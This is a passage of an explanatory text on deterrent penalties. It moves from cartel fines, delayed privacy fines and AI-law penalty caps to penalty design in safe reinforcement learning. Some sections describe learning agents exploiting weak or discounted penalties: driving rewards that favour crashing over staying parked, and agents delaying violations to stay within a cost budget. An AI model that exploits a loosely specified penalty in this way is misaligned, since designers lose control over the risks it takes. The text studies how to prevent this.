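Both estimates are best read as upper limits. They describe cartels that authorities caught, and the ones they never catch may be much better hidden. Some cartels also collapse on their own, which shortens the observed lifetimes and makes detection look faster than it is. However, most of the American cases predate 1993, when the Justice Department began guaranteeing immunity to the first firm that reported a cartel, so detection may since have improved.

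### The dispute over cartel fines

In *Cartels as Rational Business Strategy* (2012), John Connor and Robert Lande added up the fines, private damages and prison terms that American cartels faced. They concluded that the total was only 9 to 21 percent as large as it should be, and that the average sanction should increase roughly fivefold. In *Are Cartel Fines Optimal?* (2015), Marie-Laure Allain, Marcel Boyer, Rachidi Kotchoni and Jean-Pierre Ponssard found that many of the European Commission's fines were already high enough to deter.

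The two groups measure gains and detection over different periods. Connor and Lande use a cartel's total gain and the chance that authorities ever catch it, which they put at roughly a quarter. Allain and colleagues model firms that reconsider every year whether to continue, so they use one year's gain and one year's chance of detection. The two methods give very different results for the firm in the example.

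| Detection | Gain it is compared with | Minimum deterrent penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent over the cartel's whole life | €60 million in total | 60/0.25 = €240 million |
| 13 percent a year | €10 million a year | 10/0.13 = €77 million |

The Commission's €112 million is less than half the amount required under the first method but well above the amount required under the second. Allain and colleagues also object to a third calculation, which divides the total gain by the yearly probability. The result, €462 million, is six times too high because the calculation counts six years of gains but only one year of risk.

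The yearly method uses the same reasoning as Bentham's rule for coiners. With a 13 percent chance of discovery each year, the cartel earns an average of €77 million before authorities find it, and the fine must recover all of it.

Most of the gap between €240 million and €77 million comes from the detection rate, not the formula. A 25 percent chance of discovery over six years equals about 4.7 percent each year, and at that rate the yearly method also requires a fine of about €214 million. A yearly chance of 13 percent adds up to 57 percent over six years, more than twice the 25 percent that Connor and Lande use. The €112 million fine is enough if the yearly chance is above 8.9 percent, but the evidence from caught cartels can't show whether it is.

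The required fine depends just as much on the size of the overcharge. The median in Connor's large collection of estimates is about 23 percent. Boyer and Kotchoni corrected the estimates for errors and bias and found a median of about 16 percent. On sales of €100 million, and ignoring sales lost to the higher price, these overcharges yield about €18.7 million and €13.8 million a year. With detection at 13 percent, the minimum fines are €144 million and €106 million, so the same €112 million fine is too small to deter at Connor's median but just large enough at the corrected one.

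The yearly method also assumes a fixed fine, while the Commission's fine grows with the length of the cartel. After one year the fine would be €32 million, and 13 percent of that is €4.2 million, well below the year's gain of €10 million. The expected fine for another year doesn't exceed the gain until the fourth year, so a firm that couldn't be fined after leaving would join a cartel for three years and then quit. But the Commission can fine a firm for up to five years after the cartel ends. If the yearly chance of discovery stays at 13 percent during that time, a one-year cartel has a 57 percent chance of being found and an expected fine of €18 million, which is more than the firm gains by joining.

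American firms also face private lawsuits, in which victims of cartels can claim three times their losses. These damages could make the total penalty much larger than the fine, but Connor and Lande found in a later study that victims mostly recover less than they lost.

### Fines that arrive late or not at all

All these calculations assume that a firm pays its fine soon after the authority imposes it. Ireland's Data Protection Commission enforces European privacy law against many of the largest American technology companies, which have their European headquarters in Ireland. It has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, but companies had paid barely €20 million, less than half a percent, by September 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). *Data Protection Commission owed over €4 billion in fines* (Foxe, 2026) gives figures for each year up to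 2025.

| Year | Fines levied | Paid by early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | €785,000 | €75,000 |
| 2021 | €225 million | €800,000 |
| 2022 | Just over €1 billion | €17 million |
| 2023 | €1.55 billion | €815,000 |
| 2024 | €652 million | €582,500 |
| 2025 | Over €530 million | €125,000 |

Under Irish law, the regulator cannot collect a fine until a court confirms it, and most of these cases are under appeal. The regulator told Foxe that it considers none of the fines uncollectable, so half a percent is not a sound estimate of the probability of payment. The companies may eventually pay most of the money, and so far the fines have lost deterrent effect mainly because of delay.

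That loss can be large. The regulator fined WhatsApp €225 million in 2021, but the European Court of Justice did not decide until February 2026 that the company could challenge the fine, as The Irish Times' *WhatsApp wins right to challenge €225m Irish privacy fine* (2026) reports. In 2020 the regulator began investigating Google's use of location data, and it fined the company €403 million in September 2026.

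Google went to court in November to contest the fine. Suppose Google loses and pays in 2031, eleven years after the investigation began. A company that earns 10 percent a year on its money could cover the €403 million by setting aside €141 million in 2020. If no interest is added to the fine, the delay cuts its value to about a third, and it would have to be nearly three times as large to deter as much as an immediate fine.

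Interest can reverse this effect. In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for deceiving Facebook users about privacy, and the debt grows by 15 percent a year until Meta pays (Hendricks 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*). Few large companies earn that much on spare cash, so a failed appeal will leave Meta worse off than paying immediately.

### Losses beyond the fine

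A fine is often only part of what a violation costs. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017), John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo studied the share prices of firms that British financial regulators had punished. When the misconduct had hurt customers or investors, the firms' reputational losses were nearly nine times the fine. A fine of 100 would then cost a firm nearly 1,000 in total, about enough to offset a gain of 100 if one violation in ten is detected.

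But when the misconduct had hurt other people, they found no such loss. In 2005, John Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly had similarly found that companies that broke environmental rules lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, so little of the loss could have come from damage to their reputations. This is probably because customers leave a firm that cheats them, while people who live downstream of a factory have no business to take elsewhere. So regulators can rely on reputation to supplement a small fine for fraud, but not for dumping waste.

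Personal liability matters because the people who decide to break a rule usually don't pay the company's fine. If a sales manager earns a bonus from a cartel and leaves before authorities discover it, the manager keeps the bonus and the shareholders pay the fine. But under the Sherman Act, the manager also risks up to ten years in prison, and the company can't serve that sentence for them.

The heaviest sanction is losing the right to operate. After a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002, the court fined it only $500,000, but the firm had to stop auditing public companies and collapsed. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Such a sanction is large enough to deter almost any violation, but it also does great damage when it is imposed by mistake.

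Unlike fines, conduct orders directly reduce the gain from a violation. If a court makes a factory install a treatment plant and checks that it runs, the factory saves nothing by dumping and the size of the fine hardly matters. But the order must itself be enforced, and a firm that could gain by ignoring it will again weigh that gain against the penalty.

### Meta's 2026 settlement

In August 2026 Meta settled a lawsuit in which American states accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to encourage compulsive use by children and of misleading the public about the risks. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes payments of up to $17 billion over ten years and many changes to the products. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the agreement still needed court approval.

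Hong (2026) reports in *Meta's $17.1 billion settlement will be over 12-times larger than the second* that the settlement was more than twelve times as large as any other privacy settlement by a large technology company in the previous four years. It equaled 1.17 percent of Meta's market value. Meta recorded a $9.89 billion charge for the settlement in the third quarter, and Xinhua gives its operating income for that quarter, without the charge, as about $22.88 billion. At that rate, Meta earns back the charge in about 40 days.

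Nobody has published an estimate of what the disputed features earned, so it is harder to say whether $17.1 billion exceeds the gain. If the conduct lasted ten years, the settlement comes to about $1.7 billion per year, which is less than 1 percent of Meta's annual revenue of more than $200 billion. If the features raised Meta's yearly profit by more than $1.7 billion, Meta gained from them even after paying the settlement. This calculation overstates the deterrent effect because it treats detection as certain and ignores the delay between the conduct and the payment.

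Meta owes about $5 billion of the total only if rivals such as TikTok and YouTube accept similar restrictions and payments. Gioino (2026), in *Don't praise Meta 'for what the court orders them to do'*, puts the guaranteed amount at between $12.1 billion and $12.7 billion, depending on whose announcement one uses. Nothing Meta does to its own products changes whether it owes the conditional $5 billion, so that money can't deter Meta from anything. It gives the states a reason to pursue the rivals. Meta also has an interest in the states' success, because teenagers who reach a time limit on Instagram can otherwise move to TikTok.

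The changes to the products may matter more than the money. By default, users under 18 get two hours a day and no access between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift these limits. Meta must also silence notifications at night and during school hours, hide like counts, and offer a feed not personalized by an algorithm. In *Meta pledges to overhaul kids' safety protections, pay $17 billion* (Smalley, 2026), James Speta, a law professor at Northwestern University, says the restrictions are designed to reduce engagement. Advertising revenue depends on engagement, so the restrictions reduce Meta's gain from the conduct for as long as it obeys them.

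*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports several weaknesses in the settlement. The agreement doesn't restrict infinite scroll. An independent auditor will have wide access to Meta's data and staff. Meta must correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but it doesn't have to follow the auditor's other recommendations. The states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents can't check the results. Regular audits should still make violations easier to detect than they were when the states depended on whistleblowers and lawsuits.

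James Steyer, who runs the child-safety group Common Sense Media, called the settlement proof that the prospect of paying real money works. The case partly supports him. Meta had warned that damages at trial could exceed $1.4 trillion, nearly its entire market value, and it settled within days of the trial's start. But those potential damages were about 80 times larger than the amount it agreed to pay. A company that expects to settle on such terms will plan for the settlement amount rather than the damages it could face at trial.

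The New Mexico judgment against Meta tested the same question two months later. The jury had found more than 43 million violations, which at up to $5,000 each came to $219 billion, but the judge reduced the total to $25 billion. State officials had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, arguing that Meta would change only if its share price fell. The shares traded 2 percent higher after the announcement, according to *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (Schuettler, 2026). Investors may share Meta's stated confidence that it will win on appeal. Even if they expected Meta to pay in full, $25 billion was only 1.4 percent of its $1.8 trillion market value, and ordinary trading can easily hide a change of that size.

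New Mexico's judgment against Meta comes to about $12,000 per resident. At the same rate, judgments for every state would total about $4 trillion, and Meta would run out of assets long before it had paid them all.

### Penalty ceilings in AI law

Legislators have also capped penalties for AI developers. Under the European Union's AI Act, the maximum fine for a prohibited practice, such as certain kinds of manipulation, is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For providers of general-purpose models, the maximum is €15 million or 3 percent. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act allows up to $1 million per violation by developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

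Meta is a useful comparison because it launched its first frontier model in 2026. The table is based on annual revenue of $200 billion and the assumption that the authority catches one violation in four.

| Rule | Maximum penalty | Largest gain it can offset |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, prohibited practices | $14 billion | $3.5 billion |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | $6 billion | $1.5 billion |
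| California | $1 million | $250,000 |
| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | $750,000 |

Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the third quarter, or about $1 million every two minutes. Even for the smallest developer that the California penalty covers, $1 million is only 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

The state penalties may be enough for some of the duties they enforce. Both laws mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and a company saves little by withholding a document its staff have already written. But California also penalizes a developer that fails to follow its own published plan, and following the plan may mean postponing a release. A model with $1 billion in annual revenue brings in about $19 million a week. If most of that is profit, a developer that skips a week of promised testing gains far more than the maximum penalty,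 even if detection is certain.

In the New Mexico case, a limit of $5,000 per violation allowed a total penalty of up to $219 billion because the jury counted millions of violations. A developer that omits one report or ignores one step of its plan has committed far fewer violations, so its total may be much smaller even with a limit of $1 million per violation.

The European maximum fines are percentages of revenue, so they grow with the company and are much harder to ignore. But as with the 10 percent cap on cartel fines, a violation can be worth more to a developer than a fixed share of last year's revenue, especially if the developer is growing quickly. The European Commission can also restrict a general-purpose model or order its withdrawal from the market. For a developer that earns a quarter of its revenue in Europe at a profit margin of 40 percent, a six-month withdrawal would cost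 5 percent of annual revenue in lost profit, compared with a maximum fine of 3 percent.

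## Penalties large enough to make a learning agent's best policy safe

In a simulator, a programmer can set any penalty and check every step for violations, so the detection probability is 1. If each violation were a single act that was penalized immediately, any penalty larger than the gain would be enough. But a robot makes thousands of linked decisions, and the one that makes an accident inevitable may come well before the accident.

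### Failure that can no longer be avoided

Designers usually attach the penalty to a failure state, such as a collision or a fall. Suppose the warehouse robot is moving down a narrow aisle at four squares per step and can slow by one square per step. Once it brakes, it covers three squares, then two, then one, so it needs six clear squares to stop. If a person is standing five squares ahead, the robot hasn't hit anyone yet, but nothing it does will prevent the collision. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) call such a state irrecoverable in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, and give a similar example of a car approaching a pedestrian.

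A designer can list the failure states, such as collisions, without knowing much about the robot. Listing the irrecoverable states, from which failure is unavoidable, takes detailed knowledge of how the robot moves, so the designer often can't penalize them directly. The penalty for a collision therefore has to be large enough to change the robot's decisions several steps earlier, while it can still stop.

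### Why a finite penalty is enough

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that such a penalty exists under fairly mild conditions. The same action in the same state must always have the same result, rewards must stay within fixed limits, and every irrecoverable state must lead to failure within some maximum number of steps. The robot must also start in a state from which it can avoid failure forever. Under these conditions, there is a finite penalty threshold above which every policy that maximizes the return avoids failure and earns as much as any safe policy can. Mathematicians call such a penalty exact, because solving the penalized problem also solves the original problem, in which failure is prohibited.

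The proof compares the robot's options at the last moment when it can still avoid failure. If it stays safe, it never incurs the penalty, so its best return from then on is a fixed number. If it takes an irrecoverable step, it can collect only a limited reward before it fails, and it incurs the penalty within the maximum number of steps. Discounting shrinks the penalty by a limited factor, so a large enough penalty makes every irrecoverable step worse than staying safe. Delaying the violation doesn't help, because delay discounts the gain and the penalty equally.

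Once the robot avoids all irrecoverable steps, the penalty no longer affects its return, and the task reward alone determines which safe policy is best. A penalty of ten times the threshold therefore leads to the same best policy as one just above it.

The theorem doesn't cover cases where the designer allows a little risk. In one of Massiani and colleagues' examples, an unsafe action gains 1, the penalty arrives one step later and γ is 0.1, so the threshold is 10. The designer will accept the unsafe action up to 10 percent of the time. But the agent always takes it if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every mixture of safe and unsafe actions earns the same return, so the agent has no reason to settle on 10 percent. Designers usually handle such limits with methods that adjust the penalty during training.

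### Calculating the penalty

Thomas and colleagues derive an explicit figure. In their setup, a robot that fails stays in the failure state and loses C at every step from then on. Let r_min and r_max be the smallest and largest task rewards per step, and let H be the number of steps within which an irrecoverable state must end in failure. A robot that takes an irrecoverable step earns at most r_max for H steps and then −C forever, so its return is at most

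(r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ)/(1 − γ).

A robot that stays safe earns at least r_min at every step, so its return is at least r_min/(1 − γ). The safe return is larger whenever

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9 and H is 20, C must exceed 1/0.1216 − 1, or about 7.2 per step. If γ is 0.99 and H is 10, the values Thomas and colleagues used in their experiments, C must exceed 1/0.9044 − 1, or about 0.11. The last column of the table gives the single penalty, applied at failure, that is equivalent to losing C at every step forever.

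| γ | H | Weight of a loss H steps away | C per step | Equivalent single penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.0001% | 1.05 million | 2.1 million |
| 0.9 | 20 | 12% | 7.2 | 72 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 35% | 1.9 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 20 | 82% | 0.22 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 90% | 0.11 | 11 |

Most of the difference between 7.2 and 0.11 comes from discounting. A failure 20 steps away keeps 12 percent of its weight when γ is 0.9 and 82 percent when γ is 0.99. A smaller H also lowers the required penalty, because the robot has less time to profit before it fails. But the per-step figures exaggerate the difference, since the continuing losses add up over about ten times as many steps when γ is 0.99. As single penalties, the two amounts are 72 and 11.

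The bound is conservative because it assumes that the robot earns the maximum reward on its way to failure and the minimum forever if it stays safe. If a safe policy earns 0.5 at every step, C has to exceed only about 3.1 when γ is 0.9 and H is 20. For the same policy, when γ is 0.99 and H is 10, the robot needs no penalty because it would already lose all its future rewards by failing.

A higher γ can also raise the single penalty. If the robot receives a negative reward at every step, such as a charge for energy, and failure ends the run, it can avoid later losses by failing early. With rewards between −1 and 0 and H at 10, the single penalty rises from about 111 at γ = 0.99 to about 1,010 at γ = 0.999.

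Massiani and colleagues illustrate the effect of delay with a robot on a shelf. The robot loses 1 per second until it reaches the far end. If it drives off the ledge, it gains 1 per second while falling and receives the penalty when it hits the floor. Suppose crossing the shelf takes five seconds and rewards keep 37 percent of their weight after each second. By the paper's formula, the penalty must exceed 4.4 if the fall lasts one second and about 295 if it lasts five. A penalty of 1 would be enough if a sensor at the ledge imposed it and ended the run immediately. Designers should therefore penalize the earliest irrecoverable state they can identify.

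The required penalty also depends on how the task is rewarded. Massiani and colleagues also simulated a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, with a discount factor γ of 0.6. When they rewarded it only for reaching its target orbit, any penalty above zero was enough. When they gave it a reward of 1 for being near the right altitude, even at speeds that made failure inevitable, the penalty had to reach 111. When they instead subtracted reward for high speeds, it had to reach 136. The discounted altitude reward could never total more than 2.5, but a penalty eight steps away is discounted to less than 2 percent of its size.

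### When outcomes depend on chance

In a real warehouse, floors are slippery and people step out from behind shelves, so the same action can end well or badly. Suppose that some policy never causes an accident and that every other policy causes one with a probability of at least η, the violation margin. A penalty F then costs an unsafe policy at least ηF on average. Leaving discounting aside, no unsafe policy can be the best one if

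F > (highest return − lowest return)/η,

where the returns are those that policies can earn before penalties. This is the factory's g/p again, with the largest possible gain in place of g. Detection is certain here, but the accident is not, so η takes the place of p. If returns vary by 10, a penalty of just over 100 is enough at a margin of 10 percent, and a margin of 0.1 percent raises that to 10,000.

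Without a margin, even an enormous penalty can fail. Suppose the robot can exceed its safe speed by any amount s, which gains it s and causes an accident with probability s². If the penalty for an accident is F, the robot does best to speed by s = 1/(2F), for an expected net gain of 1/(4F), because a very small excess carries almost no risk. A penalty of 100 reduces the accident rate to 1 in 40,000 and a penalty of 1,000 reduces it to 1 in 4 million, but no penalty reduces it to zero. This result depends on how risk grows with speed. If the accident probability were s/10 instead, any penalty above 10 would stop all speeding, even without a margin.

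A problem with finitely many states and actions always has a margin, because there are only finitely many fixed policies to compare. The margin may be tiny, though, and a tiny margin requires a huge penalty.

Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension of their bound in which acceptable actions carry a failure risk of up to ρ, and unacceptable actions lead to failure within H steps with probability at least q. Their formula divides by qγᴴ − ρ, so it works only if unacceptable actions are clearly riskier than acceptable ones. If rewards are between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99, H is 10 and ρ is 1 percent, the penalty C must exceed about 1.2 per step when q is 50 percent and about 27 when q is 5 percent. The formula also requires that no action's risk lie between ρ and q. Thomas and colleagues don't assume this, and without it q can't exceed ρ, so the formula gives no usable penalty.

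If every policy carries some risk of an accident, no penalty can prevent all accidents. A large penalty can only make the policies with the fewest accidents earn the most reward.

### Estimating the penalty during training

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, accept that some risk may remain and define a safe policy as one that makes failure as unlikely as possible. They study tasks that end when the agent reaches either a goal or an unsafe state, and look for the smallest penalty that makes the best policy safe. Their answer is

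F = (r_max − r_min) × diameter/controllability.

The diameter is the longest average time any policy takes to finish the task from any state. Controllability measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of finishing safely. It is the smallest difference in that chance between any two policies, with each pair compared in the state where their chances differ most. The reward range times the diameter is the most one policy can gain over another, and controllability is the violation margin, so their ratio is another version of g/p.

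In the simplest example, an agent can reach the goal in two steps or an unsafe state in one, and each step gives a reward of −1. Without a penalty, the agent takes the shorter route to the unsafe state. Rewards range from −1 to 0, the diameter is 2 and controllability is 1, so the formula gives a penalty of 2. This matches the actual threshold, since the agent chooses the goal only if the reward for entering the unsafe state is below −2. If random slips reduced controllability to 0.2 and left the diameter unchanged, the formula would give 10.

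In some tasks, a penalty smaller than the formula's is enough to make the best policy safe, although Nangue Tasse and colleagues claim that any smaller penalty leaves it unsafe. If reaching the goal gave a reward of 5 in the same example, the formula would give a penalty of 12, but the agent would go to the goal without any penalty. The formula is better read as giving a penalty large enough for any rewards in the range.

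Diameter and controllability are hard to measure, so the training algorithm instead tracks the highest and lowest returns that the agent expects from any state and sets the penalty equal to the difference. This treats controllability as 1, but if the agent keeps slipping into unsafe states, the lowest expected return falls and the penalty grows.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach goals without touching hazards. The robot failed far less often than robots trained with a standard algorithm or with two methods that limit violations to a budget, but it also earned less reward. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) presents the same rule as one that can be added to any reinforcement learning algorithm, with no new settings to tune.

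The rule treats all failures as equally serious, though the 2023 article acknowledges that hitting a baby is worse than breaking a vase. A robot that has to risk one or the other needs a larger penalty for hitting the baby, which is Stigler's point about marginal deterrence.

### Policies that stay random

Many popular training algorithms reward the agent for acting partly at random, so that it keeps trying different actions. The reward includes a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the agent's choices are, scaled by a setting called the temperature, α. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) shows that under these algorithms, no finite penalty makes the best policy completely safe. The best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the return the agent expects after that action. A penalty for unsafe actions lowers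 their Q and makes them less likely, but no finite penalty can reduce their probability to zero.

A penalty can still make such choices rare. For any small probability δ, some finite penalty keeps the chance of each unsafe action at or below δ. Suppose that an unsafe action gains 1 and costs F at once, and that the agent's only other option is a safe action with the same future. The chance of the unsafe action stays below δ if

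F > 1 + α ln((1 − δ)/δ).

| Chance of the unsafe action | Penalty needed at α = 1 | Penalty needed at α = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5.6 | 47 |
| 1 in a million | 14.8 | 139 |

Without the entropy bonus, any penalty above 1 would be enough. Reducing the chance of the forbidden action from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million takes only about three times the penalty. This is usually worthwhile, because an agent that faces the choice 1,000 times at 1 in 100 will almost certainly take the forbidden action at least once. The penalty has to rise with the temperature, because at any fixed penalty a high enough temperature makes the policy dangerous again.

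Designers can remove the remaining risk after training by having the robot always take the most probable action, as many already do. If the penalty is above a finite threshold, that action is safe in every state, so the robot never fails.

Training with randomness also has an advantage, because it teaches the agent to avoid places where few safe actions remain. Massiani and colleagues trained a simulated pendulum to lean toward an angle it couldn't hold without falling. They then disturbed its motor by up to half its maximum force. Pendulums trained at a temperature of 0.1 stayed up in 16 percent of trials, while those trained at 0.5 stayed up in all of them.

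### What too large a penalty costs

In the deterministic theory, a penalty far above the threshold does not make the best policy worse, but a very large penalty can make that policy harder to learn. Nangue Tasse and colleagues varied the penalty for stepping into lava in a small grid world and found that larger penalties slowed learning. Thomas and colleagues found that simulated running robots trained with a larger C fell substantially less often during training but also took longer to learn to run well.

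A very large penalty can make it harder to learn a good safe policy because neural networks only approximate returns. Suppose a network's estimates are typically off by about 1 percent of the range of returns. If returns vary by 10 without the penalty, the typical error is 0.1. A penalty of 10,000 raises it to about 100, which is larger than any difference in return between a good safe policy and a useless one. Massiani and colleagues therefore expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice. They also point out that their proof doesn't apply to neural networks, because lowering a network's estimates for unsafe states can change its estimates for safe ones.

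As with the walkway sensor, making the penalty larger also doesn't make it arrive sooner. Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023) argue in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* that a robot penalized only when it collides has to collide many times to learn where the danger lies. They instead penalize the robot according to how often its current policy would choose the dangerous action in situations similar to a dangerous one. In their navigation experiments, robots trained this way entered far fewer unsafe states.

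A large penalty can also teach an agent not to attempt the task. Suppose a delivery is worth 10, an accident costs 5,000, and a well-trained robot has an accident once in 1,000 deliveries. It earns 5 per delivery on average, so it should make deliveries. But a beginner that has an accident once in 100 deliveries loses 40 per attempt, so it learns to stay parked and doesn't get better at delivering. Massiani and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop with a large penalty for falling. At high temperatures, some of the robots learned to stand still and collect the reward for staying upright.

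Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs Make Safer AI Agents*, use this kind of caution deliberately. Their agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but they design it to consider a large loss, −L, possible. Once it has earned high rewards for a while, it avoids unfamiliar schemes that might plausibly lead to the loss. Such an agent would explore too little by itself, so a trusted mentor guides its exploration, less and less often. The mentor also takes over whenever the agent's predicted return falls too low.

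### Collision penalties in self-driving research

Most designers have chosen penalties by hand, without calculating a threshold. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, tested how well this worked. They reviewed 19 publications on training self-driving cars by reinforcement learning, examined ten closely and could calculate the relevant returns for nine. Seven of the nine reward functions gave a higher return to a car that crashes halfway through its trip than to a car that never leaves its parking space.

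They then calculated, for each of the nine reward functions, how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. None required the car to crash less often than the researchers would expect of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. The most cautious one still favored driving over parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that teenager.

Suppose a car earns a reward of 10 per kilometer, drives 10-kilometer trips, and receives a penalty of F for each crash. A car that crashes halfway through a trip has earned 50, so with any penalty below 50 it does better than a parked car. Driving is better than parking whenever the car covers more than F/10 kilometers per crash. A penalty of 150 is more than the 100 that a whole trip earns, yet driving is still better than parking for a car that crashes every 16 kilometers. To require 100,000 kilometers between crashes,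 the penalty has to be 1 million, or 10,000 times the reward for a trip.

These results describe the rewards, not how the trained cars drove, which the researchers usually judged by other measures. One of the nine reward functions was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. Still, most of these rewards would have given an algorithm that optimized them well no incentive to drive safely.

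Knox and colleagues asked the researchers how they had chosen their rewards, and all eight teams that answered had used trial and error. They trained a car, watched how it drove and adjusted the rewards until they were satisfied. A penalty chosen this way can suit one algorithm and one length of training without reflecting any judgment about acceptable risk. At least 13 of the 19 publications also rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as staying near the center of the lane. Such rewards can make a car less safe. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages it from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

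Weighing safety against other goals remains a problem. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) sort the goals of rewards for driving agents into safety, comfort, progress and obeying traffic rules. They identify the way designers combine these goals as a limitation of existing work.

The usual argument for small collision penalties is that a larger one would leave a half-trained car parked, like the delivery robot. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but think designers can avoid it by starting with a car that already drives fairly well. Alternatively, designers can base the final penalty on the risk they will accept, start training with a much smaller one, and raise it to the full amount as the car's driving improves.

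## Penalties that the training algorithm adjusts

The self-driving researchers adjusted their penalties by hand, but an algorithm can also do this during training. The designer decides how much violation to accept, and the algorithm searches for the penalty that keeps the agent within that limit.

### A budget for violations

A Markov decision process is the standard description of a task in reinforcement learning. It lists the possible situations, the actions, the chance that each action leads to each next situation, and the rewards. A constrained Markov decision process adds a second number, the cost, which is above zero only when something unwanted happens. In the benchmark that Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) present in *Safety-Gymnasium*, for example, simulated robots incur costs by entering hazardous areas, knocking into fragile vases or moving too fast. If J(π) is the expected return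 of a policy π, J_C(π) is its expected total cost and d is the budget, the problem is to

maximize J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

Problems of this kind arise in robotics, navigation and power systems, as Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

Suppose the warehouse robot may cross the walkway four times per shift on average, and each crossing costs 1. Some crossings save more time than others. A robot that crosses x times, starting with the most valuable crossings, earns a return of

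100 + 10x − x²/2.

The first crossing is worth about 10, and each later one is worth about 1 less than the one before. Without a penalty, the robot crosses ten times and earns 150. If it keeps to the budget of four crossings, it earns 132.

To find the right penalty, the algorithm works with the Lagrangian,

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

The Lagrange multiplier, λ, is the penalty per unit of cost. Training repeats three steps. The algorithm improves the policy at the current λ, measures the cost of the new policy, and then changes λ. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation of a software library, gives the last step as

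λ ← max(λ + η(J_C(π) − d), 0),

where η is the step size. The multiplier rises when the cost is over budget and falls when it is under.

At a given λ, the robot makes every crossing worth more than λ, so it crosses 10 − λ times. With η = 0.5 and λ starting at zero, the first five rounds go as follows.

| Round | λ | Crossings per shift | Excess over budget | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 3 |
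| 2 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 5.25 |
| 4 | 5.25 | 4.75 | 0.75 | 5.63 |
| 5 | 5.63 | 4.38 | 0.38 | 5.81 |

The multiplier λ approaches 6 and the crossings approach 4. But the robot is over budget in every round, because λ rises only in response to violations. Starting with a larger λ or updating it in larger steps would prevent some of them, but OmniSafe warns that either can leave the agent with a low reward.

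### What the multiplier measures

The multiplier settles at 6 because one more crossing is worth 6 to a robot that already makes four. In general, the optimal multiplier, λ*, is the rate at which the agent's best return falls as its budget is tightened. Cutting the robot's budget from 4 to 3.9 lowers its best return by about 0.6, or 6 per unit.

This penalty equals the factory's gain, g, from the most valuable violation that the budget rules out. The algorithm finds it by trial, so the designer doesn't have to estimate it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as "a learned price of constraint violation". Governments do something similar when they cap total pollution and let firms set the price of permits by trading them.

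The budget limits only the violations that the cost signal registers. If the floor sensor misses half of the crossings, the measured cost reaches the budget of 4 when the robot actually crosses eight times, and λ settles at 4. To hold the robot to four actual crossings, the designer has to set the budget at 2. λ then rises to 12, which is g/p with g = 6 and p = 1/2. So the algorithm can find g/p without being given either number, but the designer still has to know p to choose the budget.

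Discounting can also let an agent stay within its budget by delaying violations. Many definitions discount costs in the same way as rewards, so with γ at 0.99, a violation at step 500 counts less than 1 percent as much toward the budget as the same violation at the start.

### Exact and quadratic penalties

The Lagrangian charges for every crossing, so λ has to be exactly right. At 8 the robot crosses only twice, and at 10 it never crosses. A designer can instead charge only for the excess over the budget and maximize

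J(π) − Λ max(J_C(π) − d, 0),

where Λ is a fixed weight. The first four crossings are now free, and each further one costs Λ. Any weight of 6 or more stops the robot at exactly four crossings, so this penalty is exact. With a smaller weight, the next crossing beyond the budget is still worth making. An exact penalty therefore has to be at least as large as λ*.

A third option is a penalty proportional to the square of the excess, (ρ/2) × excess². The robot then crosses 4 + 6/(1 + ρ) times.

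| Weight (λ, Λ or ρ) | Charge on every crossing | Charge on the excess | Charge on the squared excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 4.86 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | 4.55 |
| 100 | 0 | 4 | 4.06 |

The quadratic penalty never quite brings the robot down to four crossings. Going over budget by 0.01 gains about 0.06, while the penalty at a weight of 100 is only 0.005. A larger weight shrinks the violation but eliminates it only in the limit of infinite weight.

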